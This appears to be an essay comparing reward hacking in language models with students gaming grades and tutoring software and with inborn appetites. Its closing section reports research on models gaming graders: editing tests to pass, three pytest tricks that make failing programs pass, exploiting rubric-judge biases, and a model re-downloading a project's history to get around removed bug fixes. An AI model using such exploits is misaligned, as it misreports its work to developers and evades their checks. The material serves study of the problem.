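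*Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals* (Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera, 2011) reports three experiments in Swiss professional schools. Students who expected a grade became more concerned not to do worse than others, but no keener to do better than them. Promising a helpful comment along with the grade did not prevent this. In the third experiment, students who had just worked for a grade felt less that they were acting for their own reasons, and this statistically accounted for their concern about doing worse than others on the next task. Pulfrey and colleagues think the cause is students' dependence on the teacher, who controls something they need. Becker and his colleagues had reached much the same view by watching students in Kansas.

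Students learn from each other as well as from the marking. In 2008 the economists Scott Carrell, Frederick Malmstrom and James West published a study of cheating at the three main US military academies, based on self-reports from the classes of 1959 to 2002. Classmates may behave alike because they influence each other or simply because they are similar, so the economists also looked at how many of a student's classmates had cheated in high school, before they met. Each extra high-school cheater in a class led to between 0.33 and 0.47 extra cheaters at the academy.

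The estimate for someone who cheated at the academy itself was higher, between 0.61 and 0.75. If each new cheater creates 0.61 of another, one cheater leads to a total of about 2.6, including the first (1 + 0.61 + 0.61² and so on). At the upper estimate, the total is nearly four. The exact figures are uncertain because people may misremember or conceal what they did decades ago, but the result suggests that many students who cheat would not have done so in a different class.

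### Exploiting tutoring software

Teaching software is closer to a coding agent's visible tests, because it marks each answer at once and lets pupils try again. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied a program that sets mathematics problems, offers hints and moves pupils on when their answers are right. Some pupils moved on without doing the mathematics, either by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number, or by asking for hints until one gave the answer away. The researchers called this gaming the system.

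Two observers watched 70 pupils aged 12 to 14 for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision so that the pupils would not notice. They saw 24% of the pupils gaming at least once. Gaming took up only about 3% of the time, compared with about 11% for chatting, but it was strongly linked to how much pupils learned, while chatting was only weakly linked. Eight pupils gamed often. All eight had known very little at the start, averaging 8% on a test before the lesson, and they averaged 44% afterwards. Another 24 pupils who started equally low but never gamed averaged 68% afterwards. With only eight frequent gamers, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive.

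The heavy gamers spent no more time than others on other distractions, so boredom does not explain the gaming well. The researchers suspected that these pupils had performance goals, and tested the idea in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005). But *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces* reports that goals and attitudes explained little of the gaming in several studies.

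The researchers then asked whether the pupil or the lesson better predicts gaming. In one tutoring program for middle schools, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, and differences between pupils for 16%. In an algebra program each accounted for 18%, but the lesson was again the better predictor because the model had far fewer numbers to fit for 21 lessons than for 58 pupils. Pupils gamed more where the lesson was confusing, for example where the icons were hard to understand or reading the hints did not help. Baker writes in *Closing the Loop* that such features explained gaming almost six times as well as any earlier model based on differences between pupils. That comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers had tried 79 features on about 20 lessons, and with so many features some will match the pattern by luck.

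Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, found the opposite. In six college physics classes that used a tutoring program for homework, who the student was predicted gaming better than which problem they were working on. This surprised the researchers, so they checked records from high-school pupils using an algebra tutor and found the same. The two teams may have measured slightly different things. A badly designed lesson could make all its problems tempting to game, and a comparison of single problems might miss that. The two teams also used different methods to identify gaming in the records.

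The disagreement bears on whether gaming is a disposition. If the pupil is the better predictor, some children carry a tendency to game from lesson to lesson, whereas if the lesson is the better predictor, many ordinary children will game when a lesson is confusing enough. Across various tutoring systems, between 10% and 40% of students game at least some of the time, according to *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008). Both the pupil and the lesson probably matter, since most pupils in the first study never gamed, even when they knew as little as those who did.

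### What rewards do to interest

A student who likes history may come to like it less when they receive marks for it. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which a reward for something a person already enjoys can lower their interest in it after the reward ends. One explanation is that people infer their own motives partly from their circumstances. A child promised a prize for drawing may conclude that the prize, being an obvious reason to draw, was why they drew.

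Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. They picked children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon if they would draw. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third drew without getting one. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificates on offer, while observers watched through a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time with the pens, compared with 17% for those who had received no certificate and 18% for those who had received a surprise one. Getting a certificate reduced children's interest in drawing only if they had worked for it.

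The researchers had to wait until the certificates were gone to measure the children's interest, because a child who draws while a prize is on offer may be drawing for the prize. *Controlling Teaching Strategies* (Flink, Boggiano and Barrett, 1990) makes the same point about pressure from teachers, and notes that a pupil who avoids a hard task may simply be worried about grades.

Over the next 25 years psychologists ran more than a hundred experiments on the effect, but they disagreed about what the results showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined 96 of them and concluded that rewards in general do not reduce interest. They found a small negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found much more harm. When people had expected a tangible reward for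 taking part, the time they later chose to spend on the activity fell by 0.40 of a standard deviation. It fell by 0.28 when the reward depended on doing well, while praise raised it by 0.33. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci and his colleagues call the 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. A reward cannot reduce interest that people never had, so including dull tasks would hide the effect. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko answered in 2001 with a review of 145 studies that separated the two kinds of task. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. For interesting tasks, they now agreed that a tangible, expected reward reduces interest if it has little to do with how well people perform. When the reward depended closely on performance, they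 found no harm and sometimes a benefit.

The two camps still disagreed about rewards for doing well, and a school grade is such a reward. Grades also differ from the certificates and small payments in most of these experiments. Pupils receive them for years, often for work they did not enjoy to begin with, and universities and employers read them. Butler's experiments are more direct evidence about grades, and they support Deci's side, though they do not fully agree with the result on praise. Butler's *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987) compared comments, grades, praise and no feedback among 200 pupils, and found that praise worked more like a grade than like a comment.

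The economist Roland Fryer ran a much larger test in American city schools, which he reported in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011). Among other schemes, he paid pupils in Chicago for their grades and pupils in New York for their test scores, but achievement hardly changed. Questionnaires gave little sign that the money had damaged pupils' interest in learning, which counts against a large overjustification effect in ordinary classrooms. New York pupils were excited about the money. When researchers asked them how they could earn more, they talked about test-taking, such as reading the questions more carefully. None mentioned studying harder or asking a teacher about something they had not understood.

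Lepper and his colleagues found that children who had been given certificates for drawing drew less once the certificates stopped. This effect, called overjustification, is sometimes taken to show that reward creates a lasting craving for reward, but the children did not go on drawing in the hope of another certificate. If grades work the same way, a student whose university abolishes them should stop chasing marks but may not go back to reading history for pleasure. A language model would show an equivalent result if it stopped exploiting a grader once the grader was repaired, but did less honest work than it did before training.

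### Does the habit outlive school?

The student protests of 1968 to 1970 led American universities to reform many of their customs, and most experts would then have said that the grade-centred student described in *Making the Grade* had disappeared for good. Becker reports that grades were back within a few years and dominated student life more than ever. Giving higher marks did not end students' worry about them. He describes a new professor who wanted to avoid grading and gave everyone in a seminar 3.5 out of 4. Two students from another department were distressed, because 3.5 was practically a failure there.

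The students of 1975 were mostly different people from the students of 1967, but each new class had the same reasons to learn the same behaviour, because the universities still marked their work and sent the marks to employers and graduate schools. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that the habit survives without its reward. To find out whether it lasts in a person, researchers have to follow students to places where marks no longer count.

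In 2004, Trevor Harding and colleagues studied engineering students at two private American universities. The students spent about half of each year working full-time, so the researchers could compare their behaviour at university and at work. Those who reported cheating more in high school were also more likely to report cheating at university and breaking rules at work. The students described similar temptations at university and at work, and similar reasons for resisting them. Studies cited in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* also link gaming a tutoring program to later outcomes, including lower scores on state tests and lower college enrolment.

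Neither finding shows that school taught anyone to cheat. Someone who cares little about rules at 15 may still care little about them at 25, whatever happened in between, and a pupil who struggles with algebra is more likely both to game the software and to not go to college. People who admit to one kind of misconduct in a survey may also be more candid about another. A better test would compare similar people whose schools had rewarded cheating to different degrees. Carrell and his colleagues came closer with their military classes, but they measured cheating only at the academy, not afterwards.

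Graham makes the strongest claim that the habit lasts after school. He co-founded Y Combinator, which invests in and advises very young companies, and founders kept asking him for the trick to persuading investors. He told them to become a good investment by growing, and to grow by getting more users. They then asked for the trick to getting users, and had heard that they should launch on a Tuesday. When he told them to make a good product, they seemed to suspect that anything so simple must be wrong, and some took years to accept it. He concluded that school had trained them to win by hacking tests, and that they kept doing it in startups, where it does not work.

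Graham has watched many founders, and his description of them is vivid and probably accurate. His explanation is weaker, because nearly all of them had been to school and he has nobody to compare them with. Beginners in any field look for tricks, and first-time founders may have no better idea of where to start. They had also just won places in Y Combinator, a competitive programme. Graham himself mentions that raising money came at the end of it and was measured by a number, with higher numbers seeming better, so it looked like the test. Founders may have behaved like students because the programme was a lot like school, in which case the cue for the habit was still present. Graham's own history suggests that people can lose the habit, since he says he gradually undid his training over many years without noticing. He hopes that others can do it faster once they have a name for it, but offers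 no evidence that naming it helps.

### Taking the grade away

In August 2026 the University of Michigan decided to stop giving new students grades in their first semester (*To improve student mental health, University of Michigan decides to deep-six grades*, on the blog Why Evolution Is True, 2026). One student who had earned nearly all A's doubted that he would have worked as hard without grades, but thought he would have learned more. The blog's author reasonably asks how he knows this.

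Wellesley College provides some evidence on the first half of his guess. From autumn 2014, its new students took all their first-semester courses pass/fail. Lecturers still recorded letter grades, which did not appear on transcripts, so the economists Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana could compare students who started just before the change with those who started just after. Grades fell by 0.13 points on a four-point scale, or 23% of a standard deviation. Such a policy is partly meant to let students explore, and they did take more of the science and mathematics courses where marks are usually low, but in later semesters they took no more of those subjects than earlier students had. After examining whether harder courses or worse teaching could explain the fall in grades, the economists concluded that the students had probably worked less.

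Removing grades at Wellesley therefore seems to have lowered effort without creating lasting interest, at least in the subjects the economists could track. But the evidence of lower effort is itself a set of grades. Students who stopped memorising the three causes of the Schism would get lower marks even if they understood the Middle Ages just as well. Only a separate test of what they knew, like the audit tests researchers use to detect score inflation, could rule this out.

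Medical students did not slack in the same way. When the University of Virginia's medical school moved its first two years to pass/fail, Robert Bloodgood and colleagues (2009) found that students felt better and did about as well as before in their courses and on the national licensing exam. But that exam still gave them a numerical score, which hospitals used to choose trainees. This score mattered more than the grades the school had removed, so the study is weak evidence about what students do when nothing is at stake.

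What replaces the grade also matters. Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, randomly assigned nine classes of sixth-graders to get comments, grades or no feedback on two rounds of work. Comments kept pupils interested, while giving no feedback worked no better than giving grades. Afterwards, 79% of the graded pupils said they would rather have comments, and none of the pupils who got no feedback wanted that to continue. A college that abolishes grades and changes nothing else is closer to giving no feedback than to giving comments.

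### Changing the class, the code or the software

Teachers can keep grades and still put less weight on them, for example by letting pupils redo work and by not announcing who came top. Eric Anderman and Carol Midgley (2004) followed pupils from their last year of middle school into high school, and asked them how much they cheated in mathematics and what seemed to matter in their classes. Cheating rose among pupils who moved to a class where they thought mastery mattered less, and fell among those who moved to one where they thought it mattered more. However, the pupils were describing both their own cheating and their classes, and someone who has cheated has a motive to say that only marks mattered in the class.

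Honour codes aim to change what students expect of each other. Under a typical code, students promise not to cheat, often sit exams without a supervisor, and help to judge those accused of cheating. In a 1993 study, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and found that students admitted to less cheating where there was a code. Students' beliefs about their classmates' cheating predicted their own cheating better than the presence of a code did. Colleges with codes tend to be small and may attract students who like the idea, so the code may not explain all of the difference. Cheating spread at the military academies in the study by Carrell and his colleagues, although all of them had strict honour systems.

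Telling pupils to stop gaming tutoring software does not work for long. In *Gaming the System: A Retrospective Look*, Ryan Baker recalls a colleague who saw no reason to study gaming, because pupils in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. In classrooms, though, Baker's observers saw pupils stop when the teacher asked and typically start again as soon as the teacher walked away.

Baker and his colleagues then built Scooter, a cartoon puppy that watched pupils work and could respond every time they gamed. When a pupil gamed, Scooter showed displeasure and set extra exercises on exactly the material that the pupil had skipped. The exercises taught that material and made gaming much less useful as a shortcut. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2006) reports that pupils with Scooter gamed less, and that those who received many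 extra exercises learned considerably more than gamers usually do. Schools never adopted the approach widely, perhaps because it interrupts lessons or because somebody has to write the exercises.

Blocking the exploit is easier, but pupils look for another. In *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, Li, Zou and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to slow pupils down by putting a delay before each hint. The pupils just gamed the program in a different way. Li, Zou and colleagues themselves studied Kupei, a learning platform for Chinese schoolchildren. Some pupils opened a set of questions, quit to find the answers elsewhere, and came back within ten minutes to type them in. Others entered random answers to set after set until the same questions came up again, by which time they could look up or remember the right answers.

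The redesign limited how many sets on one topic a pupil could attempt in a day, warned pupils when they were on their last set, and made those who had rushed and failed go through a video or notes. Li and colleagues compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after. Quitting to find answers fell by almost two-thirds in mathematics and by about 40% in English. Memorising answers fell by only about a fifth in each subject, a drop that could have been due to chance. Pupils got more questions right, but those questions were all in Kupei, where a memorised answer counts the same as one the pupil worked out.

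## What inborn appetites are and how far experience changes them

Unlike a student's pursuit of marks, a baby's liking for sugar doesn't have to be learned. Researchers have good grounds for calling an appetite inborn if it appears before any experience that could have taught it, if nearly every member of the species has it, and if they know something about the genes or nerve pathways behind it. The liking for sweetness easily meets these conditions. The appetite for salt is a stranger case, because a rat can have it all its life without ever showing it.

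### Sweetness before the first meal

Steiner (1997), in *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*, describes giving sweet, sour and bitter liquids to babies 3 to 10 hours old who had not yet had any milk. They made the same faces as adults. Sugar makes people lick or smack their lips and relax, often with a brief smile, while bitter quinine makes them shut their eyes, gape and turn away. Steiner also tested newborns with severe malformations of the forebrain before their first feed, and they made the same faces. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, must therefore be enough to produce these expressions. These results all but rule out learning as the explanation. They also make the faces poor evidence of pleasure, since a reflex can happen without any feeling, and Steiner preferred to speak of accepting and avoiding.

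Babies' drinking choices are better evidence that sweetness works as a reward. J. A. Desor and colleagues measured these choices in newborns in 1973. According to *Developmental changes in the acceptance of the five basic tastes*, newborns can tell weaker and stronger sweet solutions apart, and they prefer the stronger ones up to a point. Sugar also dulls pain, and hospitals give it to babies during injections. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a 2025 review, links this pain relief to the brain's own opioids.

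Cats lost the appetite for sugar through a genetic change. Mammals detect sweetness with a receptor built from two proteins, each with its own gene. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that one of these genes is missing 247 DNA letters in cats, which scrambles the instructions after the gap. They found no trace of the protein in cats' taste buds. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same gap. Cats ignore sugar but respond normally to sour and bitter tastes and to the amino acids in meat.

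Losing the sweet receptor may have pushed the ancestors of cats towards meat, or a meat diet may have made the receptor useless. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* favours the second explanation, because several other meat-eating species have independently lost the same gene. Birds lost it too, and hummingbirds, which live mostly on nectar, now detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids. So a species can lose its taste for sugar and regain it, but only over many generations.

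### Wanting salt for the first time

Newborns seem indifferent to salty water. *Infants' and Children's Salt Taste Perception and Liking* suggests that this may be because their sense of salt is still maturing. They begin to like salty water at about four months. An inborn trait can appear late, as beards do, or only when the body is in a particular state, as the salt appetite does in rats.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to dread a metal lever. Whenever the lever slid into the cage, the rats got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea in their mouths. They soon turned away at the sight of the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled it, while a third lever predicted nothing.

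After at least 50 rounds of this, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that deplete sodium and produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they brought the levers back, but gave the rats no salt. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the drugs had not simply made them excitable. When their sodium returned to normal, they lost some of their interest in the salt lever.

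If wanting something depended only on how rewarding it had been in the past, the rats would have avoided the lever until they tasted the salt again and found that they now liked it, because they had only ever found strong salt disgusting. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, so the rats could not have learned earlier in life that salt cures a shortage. They had learned that this lever went with salt, but wanting salt during a shortage must have been inborn.

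Recordings of dopamine neurons, brain cells that play a large part in learning from reward, show a similar reversal. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, these cells became less active than usual when normal rats tasted salt. In rats that lacked sodium, the taste of salt excited the cells more than sugar had.

### Sources and products of reward

An appetite is a source of reward, so it can train other behaviour. *The ontogeny of face recognition* describes an experiment in which babies aged 9 and 12 weeks tasted something sweet while a researcher looked them in the eye. Calm babies later preferred to look at that researcher rather than a stranger. Neither sweetness nor eye contact alone had this effect, and crying babies never formed the preference. The babies already liked sugar, but they learned to like this particular face through reward.

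*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* puts the same idea into a computer model. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, but this model calculates it from how much closer an action brings the body to its ideal state. A mouthful of salt can therefore train an animal to come back for more when it is short of sodium, but fail to do so when it has plenty.

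Grade-chasing is learned through reward. The line between rewards and what they teach is not perfectly sharp, because something a pupil has learned to want can itself become a reward. A pupil who has learned to want good marks may work out new ways of getting them, and getting the marks then reinforces those methods. But marks should stop being rewarding if they no longer lead to anything else the pupil wants, whereas sweetness appeals even without calories, as sucralose shows.

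### Changing the diet

Experience can turn an animal against a particular food. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats avoid a flavour if they became ill after tasting it. But someone who was once sick after eating prawns may refuse them for years and still be as hungry as ever for other food. Experiments that change a person's whole diet are a better test of whether the underlying appetite can shift.

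The level of salt people prefer changes with their diet. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), Bertino and colleagues put young adults on a low-sodium diet for five months. The saltiness they liked best in soup and crackers fell, while a comparison group's did not. In *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), people on restricted diets salted a cream soup to taste, bringing it to 0.72% salt at the start and 0.33% after 24 weeks.

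People whose food contains less salt don't seem driven to make up the difference either. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), 11 students ate all their meals in a research centre, unaware that the researchers were interested in their use of saltshakers. For ten weeks their food contained about half as much sodium as before, and they replaced less than a fifth of the missing amount with table salt. But the reduced diet still contained the equivalent of about 4 grams of salt a day. The students were far from the shortage that Robinson and Berridge created in rats, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they had been short of salt.

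Sugar seems to be different. In *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (2016), Wise, Nattress and colleagues asked volunteers to replace 40% of the calories they got from sugar with other foods for three months. By the third month, the volunteers rated vanilla puddings about 40% sweeter than a comparison group did, but no more or less pleasant. Only 13 people completed the diet, and two of the four researchers worked for PepsiCo.

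Čad, Mars and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 180 Dutch adults, which they published in late 2025 as *The Sweet Tooth Trial*. For six months they supplied about half of what each person ate and drank. In one group 7% of these products were sweet, in another 35% and in the third 80%. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its real purpose. To measure liking, they served cakes, custards and lemonades at five levels of sweetness. Some were familiar, and others, such as elderflower custard, were not. The level of sweetness people preferred did not change in any group. When the supplies ended, people in the 7% and 80% groups went back to getting about 20% of their energy from sweet foods, roughly as before.

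The diets differed less than the researchers had planned. They wanted the high group to get at least 40% of its energy from sweet foods, but it reached only 27%, compared with 14% in the low group. A bigger contrast might have had an effect. In *Industry-funded study of the week*, the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2026) includes the trial in her series on industry-funded research. Companies that sell sweet products would welcome the finding that their products do not create a sweet tooth. Still, the trial was large and well disguised, and its main result agrees with that of the small 2016 trial.

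The evidence so far suggests that children's taste for sweetness is no easier to influence than adults'. *The sweet tooth of infancy* (Müller, Chabanet and colleagues) found that babies preferred a sweet solution to water by about the same margin at 3, 6 and 12 months. It also mentions babies who had regularly drunk sweetened water and later liked it more than other babies did. They did not like a sweetened fruit drink any more than the other babies, so they had probably learned to like a particular drink. *Exposure to a slightly sweet lipid-based nutrient supplement during early life* (Okronipa, Arimond and colleagues, 2019) followed up Ghanaian children from a randomised trial of a food supplement. At ages four to six, children who had eaten the slightly sweet supplement did not prefer sweeter tastes than the others did.

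People may learn how sweet a familiar drink ought to be while keeping an inborn delight in sweetness itself. *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight* tried to separate the two in adults, using juice at the sweetness each person liked best and juice they found too sweet to drink. Both juices set off small tongue movements like those newborns make in response to sugar, but people enjoyed the movements only with the undrinkable juice. The low-salt diets may have shifted a learned standard of this kind for soup and crackers. If so, the Dutch diets should have done the same for familiar cake and lemonade, but they did not. Either the diets were too mild or the taste for sugar is harder to adjust than the taste for salt.

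### Hunger on and off a drug

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone, and makes people less hungry, but it doesn't seem to change appetite permanently. In *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022) followed 327 people for a year after they stopped taking semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide had lost 17.3% of their weight in 68 weeks, and regained about two-thirds of it in the following year. Someone who began at 100 kilograms would have gone down to about 83 and back up to about 94.

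These people lost their counselling on diet and exercise at the same time as the drug, so either loss could explain the regain. *Once-weekly 2.4 mg Semaglutide for Weight Management in Obesity* describes another trial that avoided this problem. Its 803 participants had already lost an average of 10.6% of their weight on semaglutide when the researchers randomly assigned them to continue or switch to a placebo. Everyone kept the counselling. Over the next 48 weeks, those who continued lost another 7.9%, while those who switched gained 6.9%. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption*, a 2025 review, found only three studies good enough to address the question, so the exact figures may change.

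Weight is an indirect measure of appetite, because the body adjusts to weight loss in several ways that tend to reverse it. Also, a year after stopping semaglutide, 48% of those the researchers weighed were still at least 5% lighter than at the start. But the average result is what one would expect if the drug suppresses hunger without changing what causes it.

### How learned cravings fade and return

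Much of what people call appetite is learned. A child who has often had ice cream from a van will want some when they hear its jingle. If the van keeps coming but the child no longer gets any, the craving weakens. Psychologists call this extinction. *Learned Overeating* describes laboratory experiments on extinction in adults. When food stops following a cue, people's desire to eat at the cue falls, but it often stays higher than at a cue that never came with food. This can happen even when experimenters have told them no more food is coming.

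Extinguished responses can also return, as the psychologist Mark Bouton has shown in many experiments. Suppose a rat learns in one cage that a tone means food, then hears the tone without food in a second cage until it stops responding. When it goes back to the first cage, it responds to the tone again. This is called renewal, and it has been seen in humans, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*. Sometimes a response returns just because time has passed, which is called spontaneous recovery. *Minding the Gap*, a paper on addiction treatments, adds a third route called reinstatement. For example, a smoker who has spent weeks around ashtrays without smoking may feel little craving at the sight of one, but a single cigarette can bring the craving back.

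A change of cage can bring back the rat's response to the tone after extinction, so most researchers think that the animal keeps the old lesson and learns a second one, that the tone no longer means food. The second lesson seems to be more closely tied to the place where the animal learned it, so it carries over less well to a new place. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* mentions experiments in which learning and extinction both happen in one setting and the test takes place in a new one. The response still returns, although nothing has ever been rewarded in the new setting.

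*Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* summarises further support for this view from Bouton and his colleague Brooks. They showed rats a visual signal while extinguishing their response to a tone. When the rats saw the signal again in a test six days later, their response to the tone recovered less than it otherwise would have. In a similar experiment, the signal prevented renewal. The signal could work as a reminder only if the rats had learned something during extinction. These experiments do not rule out that extinction also erases part of the old learning, because a response can come back without all of it.

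Extinction, in which a habit fades once it is no longer rewarded, makes it harder to tell whether a model's reward hacking is more like grade-chasing or an inborn appetite. The habit may reappear in other settings, much as a suppressed appetite would. So if a language model is retrained until it stops hacking, but still hacks on tasks left out of the retraining, this is weaker evidence against the comparison with grade-chasing than it might seem. A clearer sign of something like an appetite would be hacking that continues at full strength on tasks where it no longer earns reward.

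The liking for sweetness cannot be extinguished in the same way, because every sweet mouthful rewards it again. Satisfying it may work better than going without. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*, a 2026 review, describes a year-long trial in which people who avoided low-calorie sweeteners came to like sweet foods more, while people who used them did not. Some AI safety proposals rest on a similar hope that developers could easily satisfy a model's unwanted drives. Appetites can also be restrained or adjusted. Semaglutide reduces appetite for as long as people take it, and low-salt diets slightly change the liking for salt. Removing an appetite is much rarer, and cats lost theirs for sweetness because of a broken gene.

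## How reward hacking forms in language models

Reinforcement learning can turn something a model does rarely and by accident into something it does most of the time, even if nobody wants it to.

### One update by hand

Several of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, a grader scores each attempt, and the method compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

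*A* = *r* − *m*

Here *r* is the attempt's score and *m* is the mean score of the group. (The usual version also divides by how spread out the scores are, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) The method then changes the weights by

*η* × the average of (*A* × *g*) over the group

where *g* is the direction that would make an attempt more likely and *η* is a small step size. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

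Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a difficult programming task. Seven are honest but fail the tests, so they score 0. The eighth changes the tests so that they always pass, and scores 1. The mean score is 0.125, so the exploit's advantage is 0.875 and each honest attempt's is −0.125. The update makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely, including any that had only one small bug. If one honest attempt had also passed, the mean would have been 0.25, and the formula would have given that attempt and the exploit the same advantage, 0.75.

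A much simpler model illustrates how this builds up. It has a single number, *z*, and the odds of an exploit are *e* to the power *z*. With a step size of 1, and if every honest attempt fails, a group of eight attempts with *k* exploits raises *z* by *k*(8 − *k*)/64. One exploit in eight raises *z* by 0.11, which takes the chance of an exploit from 12.5% to 13.7%. Four in eight raise it by 0.25, which takes the chance from 50% to 56%. Hacking should therefore spread slowly at first and then faster, until nearly every attempt is an exploit and there is little left to compare. Real models are more complicated, but real training can also show a slow start followed by a surge.

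The formula gives zero when *k* is zero. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change, so training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. If the model tries it once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 will contain it. Groups with no learning signal can be very common. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded only the final outcome, in which 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal.

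### Where the first exploit comes from

A model rarely has to invent an exploit, because it has already learned what it needs in pretraining. Its training text includes manuals for the same tools that are later used to grade its work.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, controlled this knowledge directly. They trained four open models on made-up documents describing three ways to get a faulty program past pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. The program can quit early with a code that means success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or come with a settings file that makes failed tests show up as passed. After some ordinary instruction training, the models went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a prompt that did not mention hacking.

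All four models began to hack. The researchers detected this by also running each program outside pytest, where none of the three tricks works. Two models came to favour the early exit and one the settings file, while the fourth started later and hacked less. In another version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks. Forbidding them in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

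*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking at several stages of training, on programming problems not used in that training. Qwen3-8B, an open model, had a hacking rate of 3% after supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, and 17% after reinforcement learning. An older model from the same family had a rate of 3% before either kind of training and 38% after both.

These results fit grade-chasing, which is learned, better than a sweet tooth, which is innate. Babies prefer sugar water the first time they are offered it, whereas these models hardly hacked until hacking had been rewarded. Pretraining does give a model the knowledge of how to cheat, just as most pupils know how copying works long before they do it. The models also hacked occasionally at the start of training, and reinforcement learning needs those first few attempts to have something to reinforce.

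### When hacking begins

The point in training at which an exploit starts to spread can vary a great deal, even when the exploit would have raised the score from the start. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a second language model marks written answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Such judges have hidden biases, for example toward long or flattering answers. The researchers planted their own biases by adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

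Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in eight settings, four on following instructions and four on health questions. It began hacking in six. On the instruction tasks, the model began using the favoured words at about step 116, the favoured layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. On the health questions, the same hacks began at steps 68, 91 and 460. Once hacking began, it usually spread fast.

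To find the reason, Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in good answers compared with bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On the instruction tasks, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. In both sets of tasks, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the earlier the model began to exploit it. Their explanation is that training for quality also reinforces features that tend to accompany it, so the model produces those features more often and collects the bonus more often. Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation follows from the update formula.

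In the remaining two settings, the model never adopted the exploit. One of them gave a bonus for including blessings in answers to instructions. Qwen3-4B could write blessings, and did so 99% of the time when the researchers asked for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that it wrote them too rarely without being asked for training to reinforce the behaviour, and that it might have found the exploit with more time.

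The hacking left the model with a lower score on a test of health answers than it had before training. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

New exploits can also appear as a model gets better at its job. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project's history often contains the later fix for a bug, so the developers removed the links and labels that led to it. Late in training, the model began to reconnect its copy of the project to GitHub, or to download the history with other commands. The developers could not cut off internet access because the model needed it for legitimate work, to get documentation and software packages. They instead blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word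 such as "git" or "curl", and returned a message that the action was prohibited.

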